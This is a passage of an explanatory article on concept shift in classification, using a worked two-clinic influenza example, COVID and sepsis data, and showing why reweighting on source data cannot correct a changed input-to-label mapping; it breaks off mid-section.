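# Concept shift: why a changed mapping from inputs to labels cannot be corrected from source data alone

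## What concept shift is

Concept shift occurs when the same observations indicate different things in two populations. For example, fever with a cough may usually indicate influenza in one clinic and something else in another. A statistical model trained to diagnose patients in the first clinic would then often misdiagnose patients with these symptoms in the second. The term comes from machine learning, where it names one of several ways the data used to train a model can differ from the data it is later applied to. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, judged it the hardest of the shifts that researchers had tackled.

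### Features, labels and two populations

A classifier takes in features, written X, which are the information recorded about a case, such as symptoms, age or the pixels of a scan. It predicts the label, written Y, which is the outcome someone wants to know. The source is the population that the labelled training data come from. The target is the population where people use the model.

How features and labels go together in a population is the business of its joint distribution, P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every combination of the two. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "dataset shift" for any difference at all between the joint distributions of source and target. Anything finer requires taking the joint distribution apart, and probability theory allows two ways of doing that:

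P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

The upper line multiplies the probability of each set of features by the probability of each label given those features. The second factor, P(Y|X), is the mapping, which a classifier tries to learn. It need not be deterministic. For example, of ten patients with the same symptoms, eight may have influenza and two may have something else. The lower line multiplies the probability of each label by the probability of each set of features given that label. Both lines describe the same population and are equally correct mathematically.

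The standard kinds of shift differ in which distribution is assumed to change between source and target. Under covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistical term for a feature), P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a disease becomes rarer or more common but looks the same in those who have it. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes for at least some features that occur in both populations.

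A population's support is the set of feature values that occur in it. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measures of concept shift become arbitrary when the source and target supports do not match. The source data do not determine which label would have gone with feature values that never occur in them.

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives a simple case of concept shift. A model uses a flu patient's age, general health, socio-economic status and severity of illness to predict whether the patient will recover or develop complications. Later, the people who assign the labels start to count more things as a complication, which changes the mapping from patient features to labels even though the patients are the same.

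### The two-clinic example

Let X=1 if a patient has fever with cough and X=0 otherwise, and let Y=1 if the patient has influenza and Y=0 otherwise. Suppose half the patients in the source clinic have fever with cough, and 80% of those have influenza, compared with 10% of the rest. Out of 100 patients, 40 have both the symptoms and influenza, 10 have only the symptoms, 5 have influenza without the symptoms, and 45 have neither.

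In the target clinic, 70% of patients have fever with cough. In the first version of the example, the mapping is the same as in the source. In the second, another infection that causes fever and cough is also circulating, and only 30% of patients with those symptoms have influenza. The table gives both versions and the quantities from the other factorisation, which follow by arithmetic.

| | Source | Target, mapping unchanged | Target, mapping changed |
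|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever and cough, P(X=1) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Influenza among those with the symptoms | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Influenza among those without them | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Influenza overall, P(Y=1) | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Symptoms among those with influenza | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Symptoms among those without influenza | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Error of "diagnose influenza if X=1" | 15% | 17% | 52% |
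| Lowest possible error | 15% | 17% | 24% |

A model trained in the source clinic will arrive at the rule "diagnose influenza if X=1", and rightly so, because influenza is the likelier label with the symptoms and the less likely one without them. The rule errs on the patients who have the symptoms but not influenza and on those who have influenza but not the symptoms:

Source: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15

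Target, mapping unchanged: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17

Target, mapping changed: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52

In the unchanged target, the rule has a slightly higher error rate than in the source because more of the patients are of the kind that is harder to diagnose, but no rule based on these features could do better there. In the changed target, the rule does worse than random guessing. The best rule there is never to diagnose influenza, which errs only on the patients who have it, so its error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.24. A classifier's excess error is the difference between its error rate and the lowest possible in the same population, which here is 28 percentage points. More data from the source clinic would not reduce it, since the rule is already the best possible for the source.

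The change in the two-clinic example does harm because the probability of influenza among patients with the symptoms crosses one half, falling from 80% to 30%. If it had fallen only to 60%, the old rule's error in the target would still rise to 31%, but influenza would remain the likelier diagnosis for those patients. The old rule would therefore still be the best one, and its excess error would be zero. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019) builds on this milder case, in which the probabilities differ between source and target but the "true label" for given features is the same in both.

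### Real shifts mix the kinds

In the changed target clinic, both P(X) and the mapping differ from the source's. If the patient mix changes first, it accounts for 2 points of the rise in error and the mapping for 35. If the mapping changes first, it accounts for 25 points and the patient mix for 12. Both factors also change in the other factorisation, P(Y)P(X | Y). Influenza has become rarer, and the symptoms have become much more common among patients who do not have it. The symptoms of patients who do have influenza are almost the same as before, as one would expect if a second infection has appeared.

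Moreno-Torres and colleagues excluded shifts that change both P(X) and the mapping from their definition of concept shift, which holds P(X) fixed when features cause the label. They put these mixed shifts in a residual category because they considered them rarer and impossible to solve. Later writers mostly disagree that they are rare. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) starts from the premise that real shifts combine a change in the features with a change in the mapping, and *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) also calls it common for the mapping to change when the features do.

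The later view is more plausible. In *Dataset Shift*, a lecture on machine learning for healthcare, Kellis lists ways two hospitals might differ: machine biases, the age and health of the population, treatment patterns, and environmental and socio-economic factors. Together, these differences are unlikely to change only one factor of the joint distribution. The definition of concept shift used here therefore requires only that the mapping differ, whether or not P(X) also changes.

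### Label shift changes the mapping too

It is tempting to think of label shift as the case where the mapping is safe and only the frequencies move. This is wrong. If influenza becomes rarer, a patient with fever and cough is less likely to have it, even if the disease produces the same symptoms as ever. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, derive the new mapping from the old one:

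P_T(y|x) = w(y) P_S(y|x) / Σ w(y′) P_S(y′|x), where w(y) = P_T(y) / P_S(y)

S and T stand for source and target, and the sum runs over all labels y′. The formula multiplies the old probability of each label by the ratio of its new frequency to its old frequency, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

With two labels, label shift multiplies the odds (the probability of influenza divided by the probability of no influenza) by the same number for every patient, whatever their symptoms. If label shift reduces influenza at the source clinic from 45% of patients to about 17%, the overall odds fall to a quarter of what they were. For patients with fever and cough, the odds fall from 4 to 1, and the probability of influenza falls from 80% to 50%. For the others, the odds fall from 1/9 to 1/36, and the probability falls from 10% to just under 3%.

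So, read literally, the definition of concept shift includes most cases of label shift. Label shift is more constrained, though. With two labels, one unknown number determines the whole change (with more labels, one fewer than the number of labels), and unlabelled target data, meaning features from the target without their outcomes, are often enough to estimate it. An unrestricted change in the mapping has a separate unknown for every set of feature values. The change in the target clinic is unrestricted in this sense, because no single multiplier could lower the odds of influenza from 4 to 3/7 for patients with the symptoms and leave them unchanged for patients without.

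Label shift and covariate shift can, however, hold together when the features completely determine the label, as the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in Dive into Deep Learning points out. The odds are then zero or infinite, so multiplying them changes nothing.

The same chapter recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the features, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift when the features cause the label. Moreno-Torres and colleagues go further and define covariate shift only for problems where the features cause the label. The unchanged target clinic falls outside that definition because it is a diagnostic problem, but P(Y|X) can easily stay fixed in such a problem. If people without fever and cough tend to stay away from the second clinic, whether or not they have influenza, a larger share of its patients will have those symptoms, but P(Y|X) will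 be the same because the selection depends only on symptoms.

### Concept shift depends on which features someone recorded

P(Y|X) conditions only on the features in X and averages over everything else. If a variable left out of X matters for the label, and its frequency differs between the populations, then the mapping differs too. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) uses the example of a model that predicts heart disease from features such as obesity. The model is trained on the general population and then applied to recent smokers in a rehabilitation centre, where the same degree of obesity goes with a different risk. If smoking is the only unrecorded variable that changed, adding it to the features makes the mapping the same in both places and leaves only covariate shift, since the centre has a higher proportion of smokers.

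The two clinics can show this in numbers. Suppose that both clinics had swabbed their patients for the other infection. Among patients with fever and cough, let the swab be positive for 12.5% in the source and 75% in the target. Let influenza be present in 90% of those with a negative swab and 10% of those with a positive one, in both clinics alike. (For patients without the symptoms, let the swab make no difference.) Averaging over the swab gives back the original figures:

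Source: 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8

Target: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

There is no concept shift between these clinics if the swab is recorded, but there is a severe one if it isn't, even though the patients and their illnesses are the same either way.

In a census example from Cai and colleagues, a model that predicts whether people have jobs is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. If accuracy drops because people with the same recorded demographics have jobs at different rates in the two states, the researchers suggest either collecting new labels in Maryland or looking for additional features that make the relation between features and employment similar in both states.

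The second option works only if someone knows which feature is missing and has recorded it in both the source and the target. If the meaning of the label itself has changed, as with the flu complications, measuring more about the patient will not help. Adding "which clinic" as a feature would make the mapping the same everywhere by construction, but the source would contain no cases with the target's value of that feature, so a model could learn nothing about the target from the source.

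### Names for the same thing, and for other things

An older name for concept shift is concept drift. In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat (1996) studied programs that learn from a stream of examples while a hidden context changes the right answer. For example, "mild weather" means one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa. They trace the term "concept drift" to earlier work such as Schlimmer and Granger (1986). Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed "concept shift" instead, to match "covariate shift" and the names of other kinds of shift.

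The proposal did not settle the terminology. "Drift" usually suggests change over time, but authors differ on what has to change. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) applies "concept drift" to any unforeseeable change over time in the joint distribution, including covariate shift. Many people who work on data streams therefore distinguish "real drift", which normally means a change in P(Y|X), from "virtual drift", a change in P(X) only. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) reserves real drift for cases where P(X) stays the same, whereas *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* allows P(X) to change as well and gives "class drift" and "conditional change" as further synonyms. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) allows real and virtual drift to occur together, for instance when new kinds of cases appear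 while the boundary between the labels moves among the old ones. *Learning from Data Streams*, however, writes real drift as a change in P(X|Y).

"Posterior drift" and "posterior shift" also refer to changes in P(Y|X), the probability of the label given the features. *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025) requires P(X) to be equal in source and target, while *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* requires only that the two feature distributions have the same support and well-behaved densities. Cai and colleagues, as well as Chen and Xia, use the name "Y|X-shift", which is awkward but hard to misread.

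In *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020), "conditional shift" means that P(X|Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same, not that P(Y|X) changes, as the name might suggest. The two ideas overlap, because a change in P(X|Y) leads to changes in both P(X) and P(Y|X) (*Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks*, 2018). When P(Y) changes as well, as in the changed clinic, the name is "generalised target shift", where "target" means the label, not the population. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift through P(X|Y) for problems where the label causes the features, and their standard example is medical diagnosis. In their work on describing drift, Webb, Lee and colleagues use "concept shift" more broadly, for what happens when a model learned from one distribution has to work on data from another.

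## Why the same inputs come to mean different outcomes

A second infection is only one possible cause of the changed mapping in the two-clinic example. Doctors might also redefine influenza or test for it differently, patients might respond to the model, or a fact the model relies on might stop being true.

To show that any of these has changed P(Y|X), someone has to compare cases with the same features in both populations and find that their labels differ. A fall in accuracy is not enough, because the error of the rule "diagnose influenza if X=1" rose from 15% to 17% when only the mix of patients changed. Accuracy can also improve when the mapping changes. If the rate of influenza among the source clinic's patients with fever and cough had risen from 80% to 95%, the rule's error would have halved to 7.5%.

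Research on "drift" often reports a fall in accuracy without establishing its cause. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict whether a student will get the next exercise right. The researchers trained each model on one academic year between 2019 and 2024 and tested it on the later ones. All the models got worse. The most stable one lost about 0.03 of AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), and the one with the most parameters lost about 0.17. The researchers conclude that the models are vulnerable to concept drift, which they define as a change in P(Y|X). But the platform had 437,500 students in its busiest year and 50,896 in the last, so the kinds of students using it may well have changed. The way students learn may also have changed, but the fall in AUC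 is not enough to establish that.

### An unrecorded variable changes

Let U be something that matters for the label but is missing from the features, such as the swab result in the previous section. The mapping averages over it:

P(y|x) = Σ_u P(y,u|x) = Σ_u P(y|x,u) P(u|x)

The first step adds up the probability of the label over every value u that U can take. The second splits each term into the probability of u given the features and the probability of the label given both. Now suppose that P(y|x,u) is the same in source and target, which is what it means for the underlying biology to be fixed. Subtracting the source mapping from the target mapping gives

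P_T(y|x) − P_S(y|x) = Σ_u P(y|x,u) [P_T(u|x) − P_S(u|x)]

If U has only two values, the right-hand side is a product of two differences:

[P(y|x,u=1) − P(y|x,u=0)] × [P_T(u=1|x) − P_S(u=1|x)]

For patients with fever and cough in the two clinics, where u=1 is a positive swab for the other infection, the change is (0.1 − 0.9) × (0.75 − 0.125) = −0.5, which is the whole fall from 80% to 30%. If either difference were zero, the mapping would not change, so a missing variable changes the mapping only if it affects the label among patients with the same features and its frequency among those patients changes.

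In one well-documented case, loss of smell was a strong sign of COVID-19 until the Omicron variant replaced Delta around the end of 2021. X is the symptom, Y is infection, and U includes the variant a person has been exposed to, which a symptom questionnaire cannot measure.

*COVID-19 Symptoms and Duration of Rapid Antigen Test Positivity* (Marquez, Kerkhoff and colleagues, 2022) reports symptoms and rapid test results from a walk-up testing site in San Francisco. The table is calculated from its counts of people with at least one symptom. The last column shows what would have happened under label shift, where infection became more common but caused the same symptoms as it did under Delta.

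| | Delta | Omicron BA.1 | Omicron BA.1 under label shift alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tests among people with loss of taste or smell | 35% | 56% | 81% |
| Positive tests among everyone else | 7% | 41% | 37% |
| Positive tests overall | 9% | 42% | 42% |

Among people who came for a test, those with loss of smell were more likely to be infected under Omicron than under Delta, even though the symptom had become a much weaker sign of infection. Their probability of infection rose because infection had become so common among everyone tested. Under Delta, the odds of a positive test were about 7.1 times as high with the symptom as without it, but under Omicron they were only 1.8 times as high. Label shift would not have changed that ratio, since it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number.

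In the same counts, accuracy is a poor guide to concept shift. Under Delta, the best rule based on this symptom alone was to predict "not infected" for everyone, because even people who had lost their sense of smell were more likely to test negative. That rule was wrong for 8.5% of people under Delta and 41.6% under Omicron. The best rule under Omicron, which predicts infection for those with the symptom, would still have been wrong for 41.2%, an improvement of less than half a percentage point. Almost all of the rise in error occurred because the symptom was a weak predictor of infection under Omicron, which a new rule could not have fixed. A model that reported probabilities would have done much worse, because it would have given people without the symptom a 7% chance of infection when the true figure was 41%.

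People who go to a testing site are not a random sample, and Marquez and colleagues found that their age, sex and ethnicity differed between the periods. *Variant-specific symptoms of COVID-19* (Whitaker, Elliott and colleagues, 2022) used a survey of more than 1.5 million adults in England that avoided part of this problem by inviting people at random, although in most rounds at most about a quarter responded. After adjustment for age, sex and vaccination, loss of smell was associated with 73 times the odds of a positive swab under Delta, 13 times under Omicron BA.1 and 17 times under BA.2. These ratios fell as clearly as those in San Francisco, but they are much larger, partly because most of the people in the comparison had no symptoms.

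So the mapping did change, but which unrecorded variable was responsible is less certain, because immunity from vaccines and earlier infections was changing at the same time as the virus. The variant seems the more likely explanation. In a household survey across the United Kingdom, Vihta, Pouwels and colleagues (*Omicron-Associated Changes in Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2) Symptoms*, 2022) found that 45% of symptomatic infections involved loss of smell near Delta's peak and 13% near BA.1's. The difference was broadly similar in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and in first infections and reinfections.

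Vaccination does matter in screening for cervical cancer. There, an abnormal smear is the feature, and the label is whether further examination finds high-grade disease, meaning cancer or cell changes that may lead to it. Teoh, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Test Performance of Cervical Cytology Among Adults*, found high-grade disease in 17.4% of women with abnormal smears who had been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancer, and in 21.3% of those who had not. About 35% of the women with abnormal smears were vaccinated, and the formula gives back the overall figure:

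0.35 × 17.4% + 0.65 × 21.3% = 19.9%

If the vaccinated share rose to 80% and nothing else changed, 18.2% of women with an abnormal smear would have high-grade disease. That is a small change, but the "vaccinated" group combines women with very different rates of disease. The figure was 11.9% among fully vaccinated women who had their first dose before age 21, and 30.7% among those who started later. In a population where nearly everyone is vaccinated as a child, the mapping could therefore be very different from the one in this study.

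These figures compare groups within one population, so they show that the mapping depends on vaccination, not that it has changed over time. Some evidence of a change over time comes from Scotland and a different examination, colposcopy, in which a doctor views the cervix through a magnifying instrument. The review *Are We Facing a New Colposcopic Practice in the HPV Vaccination Era?* cites a fall in how often a biopsy confirmed the high-grade disease a doctor had seen this way in women aged 20 and 21, from 79% in 2008/9 to 67% in 2013/14.

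The assumption that P(y|x,u) stays fixed may also fail. Teoh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which infections with HPV types that the vaccine does not target fell only where more than half of the population was vaccinated. A smear from a woman of given vaccination status may therefore mean different things depending on how many other people are vaccinated.

### Someone redefines the label

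The meaning of a diagnosis can change even when the patients stay the same. Sepsis, for example, is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. There is no single test for it, so doctors diagnose it by criteria that committees revise from time to time. Sepsis-2, the older criteria for what was then called "severe sepsis", required a suspected infection, at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body and at least one failing organ. Sepsis-3 dropped the signs of inflammation and requires a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems.

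Abe, Yamakawa and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemiology of sepsis and septic shock in intensive care units*, applied the Sepsis-2 and Sepsis-3 definitions to the same 618 patients with infections in 22 Japanese intensive care units. Under Sepsis-2, 48.1% of the patients had septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, compared with 17.6% under Sepsis-3.

This is the cleanest evidence one could ask for that P(Y|X) changed. The overall frequency of a label is the average of the mapping over the features:

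P(y) = Σ_x P(y|x) P(x)

Both definitions apply to the same patients, so P(x) is the same whichever features we record. If P(y|x) had also stayed the same for every x, P(y) would not have changed. P(y) fell by 30 percentage points, so P(y|x) must have changed for at least some patients. This would be harder to establish by comparing two different groups of patients, because P(x) could also differ between them.

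The overall frequency can also hide most of the change. In the Japanese data, 85.8% of patients met the old definition of sepsis as a whole, and 92.1% met the new one. But 15.7% of patients met only one of the two definitions (29 only the old and 68 only the new), which is about two and a half times the difference between the two frequencies.

The effect of a new definition also varies from place to place. Of the 297 Japanese patients in shock by Sepsis-2, at least 188 (63%) lost the diagnosis under Sepsis-3, because only 109 patients were in shock by Sepsis-3 at all. In *Characteristics of Sepsis-2 septic shock patients* (2021), Vermassen, Decruyenaere and colleagues found that only 233 of 1,198 patients (19.4%) in a Belgian intensive care unit lost the diagnosis. A hospital therefore could not simply use another hospital's correction to adapt its model to the new definition.

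Sepsis labels may be about to change again. In October 2025, a revised score, SOFA-2, came out with changes to all six organ systems, which according to *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* may substantially alter who counts as having sepsis. The criterion "a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score" can keep its wording while the patients who meet it change. This matters for models already in use. Epic, which makes hospital records software, released the second version of its widely used sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained on Sepsis-3 labels, which were then based on the original score.

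The revision may well be an improvement. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* cites an AUC of 0.79 for predicting death with the new score and 0.77 with the old. But a model trained on the old labels gives wrong answers under the new definition, even if that definition is better. Similarly, when a website rewrites its rules on harassment, a comment that was acceptable under the old rules can break the new ones.

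### Sites and annotators measure the label differently

Two hospitals can agree on a definition and still record different labels for the same patient, because one of them tests more people, reads scans more cautiously or trusts different records. Suppose that the patients in the second clinic are exactly like those in the first, but that the clinic tests only three in eight of those with fever and cough and records everyone else as not having influenza. The recorded frequency of influenza among patients with these symptoms is then

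0.8 × 3/8 = 0.3

These are the same 80% and 30% as before, but this time nobody's illness has changed. The mapping has changed, and this counts as concept shift, only if Y is the recorded diagnosis rather than whether the patient actually has influenza. If Y is actually having influenza, the old model is right about patients whose records are wrong, and correcting it with the second clinic's records would make it worse at finding influenza.

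This can happen in cervical screening. *Impact of HPV vaccination on cervical screening performance*, a population-based cohort study, found that high-grade disease after a mildly abnormal smear had become less common among vaccinated women, and had declined more than after a severely abnormal one. The likely reason is a 2015 policy change: clinics began testing women with mildly abnormal smears for HPV first instead of sending them straight for a biopsy, so fewer had a biopsy and fewer had disease on record. The recorded mapping therefore changed partly because clinics did fewer biopsies. The policy probably reduced diagnoses less than it reduced biopsies, since the HPV test is meant to pick out the women most likely to need one.

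Even with the same patients and the same tests, the label depends on how someone reads the records. Teoh and colleagues first extracted diagnoses from coded hospital data, then had software read the doctors' notes, with manual checks where necessary. This second step changed the diagnoses of 609 women, 1.3% of those in the study, making 327 diagnoses more severe and 282 less severe. These changes mostly cancelled out and did not affect the study's conclusions. In a hospital where they all went in one direction, they would have changed the mapping from inputs to labels.

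Such choices seem to matter more for sepsis, judging by Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*. But the finding in their title is about performance, which can change for several reasons at once. According to *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a systematic review, the choice of definition affects both how many patients have sepsis and when it is considered to have started. A model that has to predict an earlier onset has a harder task, even if every patient's diagnosis stays the same.

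When people judge whether a comment is toxic, there is often no underlying fact for the labels to get wrong. Annotators with different backgrounds can read the same joke or the same slur differently, and each of them may be reporting their own judgement perfectly accurately. The missing-variable formula covers this case if U is the group that an annotator belongs to:

P(toxic | text) = Σ_g P(toxic | text, g) P(g | text)

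Suppose 80% of one group of annotators and 20% of another would call a certain comment toxic. If the first group does three quarters of the labelling, 65% of the comment's labels will be "toxic". If it does one quarter, 35% will be. With majority voting, the comment's final label is then likely to flip, although nobody has changed their mind. To show that this has happened between two real datasets, researchers would need both groups to label the same comments. If the groups label different comments, one may use "toxic" more often just because its comments were more toxic.

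### People respond to the model

The changes described so far would have happened whether or not anyone used the model, but using a model can also change the mapping. People may change their behaviour because of the model, or a prediction may lead to action that alters the outcome. Machine learning researchers call problems where the data change in response to the model "performative prediction".

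Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, illustrate the first possibility with an imaginary loan applicant who has $40,000 of debt and $20,000 in savings. The lender's model gives debt a weight of −10 and savings a weight of +5, so the applicant improves the score by using all of the savings to pay off half of the debt. The applicant's net worth stays at −$20,000.

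Whether the mapping has changed depends on whether the applicant is now more likely to repay the loan. If the applicant has become as reliable as other people with $20,000 of debt and no savings, then only P(X) has changed and the mapping still holds. Chen and colleagues make this assumption in their treatment of strategic behaviour. If the applicant is exactly as reliable as before, the new features go with a different outcome, and the mapping has changed. Classic work on "strategic classification" assumes this second case, since it treats any change to the features as gaming. Chen and colleagues also consider a third possibility, in which people copy those who do well under the model, and treat it as label shift.

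Suppose the first clinic starts giving priority to patients with fever and cough. Of every 100 patients, 50 don't have these symptoms, and 20 of those 50 begin to game the system by claiming that they do. On average, two of those 20 have influenza. The clinic now records fever and cough for 70 patients, of whom 40 + 2 = 42 have influenza, so the probability of influenza given the recorded symptoms falls from 80% to 60%. The old rule would still be the best one available unless more than three quarters of the patients without symptoms claimed to have them.

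Attackers can change the mapping by studying which features a detector associates with ordinary software and building malware that has them. As more attackers do this, a larger share of the programs with those features is malicious, so P(Y|X) changes for the inputs the detector is most likely to classify as harmless. A detector's accuracy can also fall over the years because attackers write programs unlike any in its training data, or because ordinary software changes. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the mapping has changed. To show that, one would have to find old and new programs with the same features and compare what share of each group is malicious.

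The second possibility is that people act on the prediction and prevent the outcome. Suppose Y in the two-clinic example now means "gets seriously ill within a week", and the probability is still 80% for patients with fever and cough. The clinic treats everyone the model flags, and the treatment prevents five out of eight of these illnesses. Now 0.8 × 3/8 = 30% of the flagged patients become seriously ill. The model looks very inaccurate because its predictions led to effective treatment.

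Treatment is the unrecorded variable U here. Untreated patients with fever and cough have the same risk of serious illness as before. But a model retrained on the new records would learn that patients with these symptoms are fairly safe, and if the clinic then stopped treating them, more of them would become seriously ill again. Recording treatment as a feature helps only partly, because a treatment that begins in response to an alert is not known when the model makes its prediction.

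The evidence for performative effects is much weaker than the evidence for the changes in symptoms and definitions. The loan applicant is a hypothetical example. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% increase in deaths for each hour of delay in treating sepsis, so a model that predicted death and led to earlier treatment could plausibly make its own predictions wrong. But that figure describes the effect of treatment timing and would hold even if no one used a model. Direct evidence would have to compare outcomes for patients with the same features before and after a hospital started using a model.

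### The facts change

When someone asks a language model a question, the question is the input and the correct answer is the label. Often only one answer is correct, so if the facts change, the probability that the old answer is right drops from one to zero.

The SOFA score is another example. Before October 2025, the correct answer to "How does the latest SOFA score take urine output into account?" came from the original 1996 rules. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* reports that the new version uses thresholds that depend on body weight. The question is the same but its correct answer is different, so the mapping has changed. A language model trained only on text from before the revision has no data from which to learn the new answer. The study is about the score and its effect on patients, so it doesn't estimate how often language models give the outdated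 answer.

A gradual change can also cause a fact to change abruptly. For example, a patient with fever and cough at a particular clinic probably has influenza as long as more than half of such patients there do. If that share falls steadily from 80% to 30%, the answer to "Does this patient probably have influenza?" changes only once, on the day the share passes 50%.

The unrecorded variable in these cases is the date. "How did the latest SOFA score take urine output into account in 2024?" will always have the same answer because it specifies the year. But adding today's date to a question doesn't help by itself, just as adding "which clinic" as a feature didn't. The model also has to get the new fact from somewhere else, such as a document supplied with the question.

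Falling accuracy is ambiguous for language models too, as it is for students and malware. A model may do worse on questions about this year than on questions about two years ago because old questions have new answers, or because the new questions mention people and events that did not appear in its training text. Only the first is concept shift. To tell the two apart, researchers need questions that made sense at both times, and the correct answer to each question at each time.

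## Why reweighting and feature alignment leave the old mapping in place

Suppose the first clinic has recorded symptoms and confirmed diagnoses, but the second has recorded only symptoms. Reweighting and feature alignment are the usual ways to adapt a model with such data. Reweighting changes how much each patient from the first clinic counts in training. Feature alignment changes how the model represents patients, so that the two clinics look alike. Both can work when only the mix of patients differs, but neither uses any information about what fever with cough indicates in the second clinic.

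### The step that drops the mapping

Let ℓ(h(x), y) be 1 if a classifier h gives the wrong label to a patient with features x and label y, and 0 otherwise. The target error of h is the average of this loss over target patients:

R_T(h) = Σ_{x,y} ℓ(h(x), y) P_T(x,y)

Multiplying and dividing by P_S(x,y) turns it into an average over source patients:

R_T(h) = Σ_{x,y} ℓ(h(x), y) P_S(x,y) × [P_T(x,y) / P_S(x,y)]

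The ratio in brackets is a weight. It is above 1 for patients of a kind that is more common in the target than in the source. It has two factors:

P_T(x,y) / P_S(x,y) = [P_T(x) / P_S(x)] × [P_T(y|x) / P_S(y|x)]

The derivation so far holds for any shift, provided that every combination of features and label found in the target also occurs in the source. The first factor compares how common the features are in the two populations, so unlabelled target data are enough to estimate it. The second factor compares the two mappings, so estimating it requires labels from both populations.

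Methods for covariate shift set the second factor, P_T(y | x) / P_S(y | x), to 1. The remaining weight, w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x), depends only on the features, so it cannot account for the new mapping. Kouw and Loog (2019) give the same derivation in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* and exclude concept shift because correcting it would require labelled data from both populations.

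In the two-clinic example, the feature weights are 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for patients with fever and cough and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the others. The table compares these weights with the full weights for the changed target.

| | Source patients out of 100 | Weight from features alone | Full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and influenza | 40 | 1.4 | 0.525 |
| Symptoms, no influenza | 10 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Influenza, no symptoms | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
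| Neither | 45 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The rule "diagnose influenza if X=1" is wrong about the 10 patients in the second row and the 5 in the third, so the two sets of weights give these estimates of its target error:

Features alone: (10 × 1.4 + 5 × 0.6) / 100 = 17%

Full weights: (10 × 4.9 + 5 × 0.6) / 100 = 52%

The first estimate is correct for the target with an unchanged mapping. For the changed target, it is 35 percentage points too low.

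Retraining on the weighted data does not help either. With feature weights, the 40 patients who have both the symptoms and influenza count as 56, and the 10 who have only the symptoms count as 14. Influenza still makes up 56/70 = 80% of the group, so the model learns the same rule as before. This happens with any weight that depends only on the features, since it multiplies every label by the same number and then cancels:

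w(x) P_S(x,y) / Σ_{y′} w(x) P_S(x,y′) = P_S(y|x)

Better estimates of the weights would not change this, because the estimation methods Kouw and Loog describe all compare only source features with target features. One simple method trains a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. With 100 patients from each clinic, 70 of the 120 who have fever and cough come from the target, so the odds are 70 to 50, which gives a weight of 1.4. Other methods choose weights that match the average source features to the target's, or that minimise some other distance between the two.

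### Reweighting can make things worse

Reweighting never changes the mapping in the training data, but it can still change a model that is too simple to fit that mapping and has to compromise between groups of patients. Kouw and Loog note that, with unlimited data, weighting helps only in this case. A model that can represent the true mapping will learn it without weights.

An extreme example is a model that has to give every patient the same diagnosis. In the source, 45% of patients have influenza, so the best such model never diagnoses it. After reweighting, patients with influenza make up 59% of the source data, so the best model always diagnoses it. If the mapping is unchanged, reweighting lowers the target error from 59% to 41%. But in the changed target only 24% of patients have influenza, so reweighting raises the error from 24% to 76%.

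The weights don't show whether this problem is present. One standard condition for reweighting to work is that the average squared weight in the source is finite, and large values mean that a few source cases dominate the training. For the two clinics, the average is 0.5 × 1.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 1.16, barely above the value of 1 for identical populations. By this measure, reweighting should be very reliable whichever version of the target is real.

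It is therefore important to have an independent reason to think the mapping is the same. Kouw and Loog say that the mapping stays the same under sample selection bias, where the source is a skewed sample from the population of interest. That is true if selection depends only on the recorded features, but it can fail if selection also depends on the label. For example, if the source clinic had lost the records of half of its patients who had fever and cough but not influenza, 40 of the 45 remaining patients with those symptoms would have influenza, or 89% instead of 80%. The mapping in the data would be wrong even for the clinic they came from.

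### More source data give a more precise wrong answer

With a larger source sample, the reweighted estimate varies less from sample to sample. If the weights are known exactly, the estimate for the two clinics has a standard error of about 0.43/√n, where n is the number of source patients. The middle 95% of estimates would fall in these ranges:

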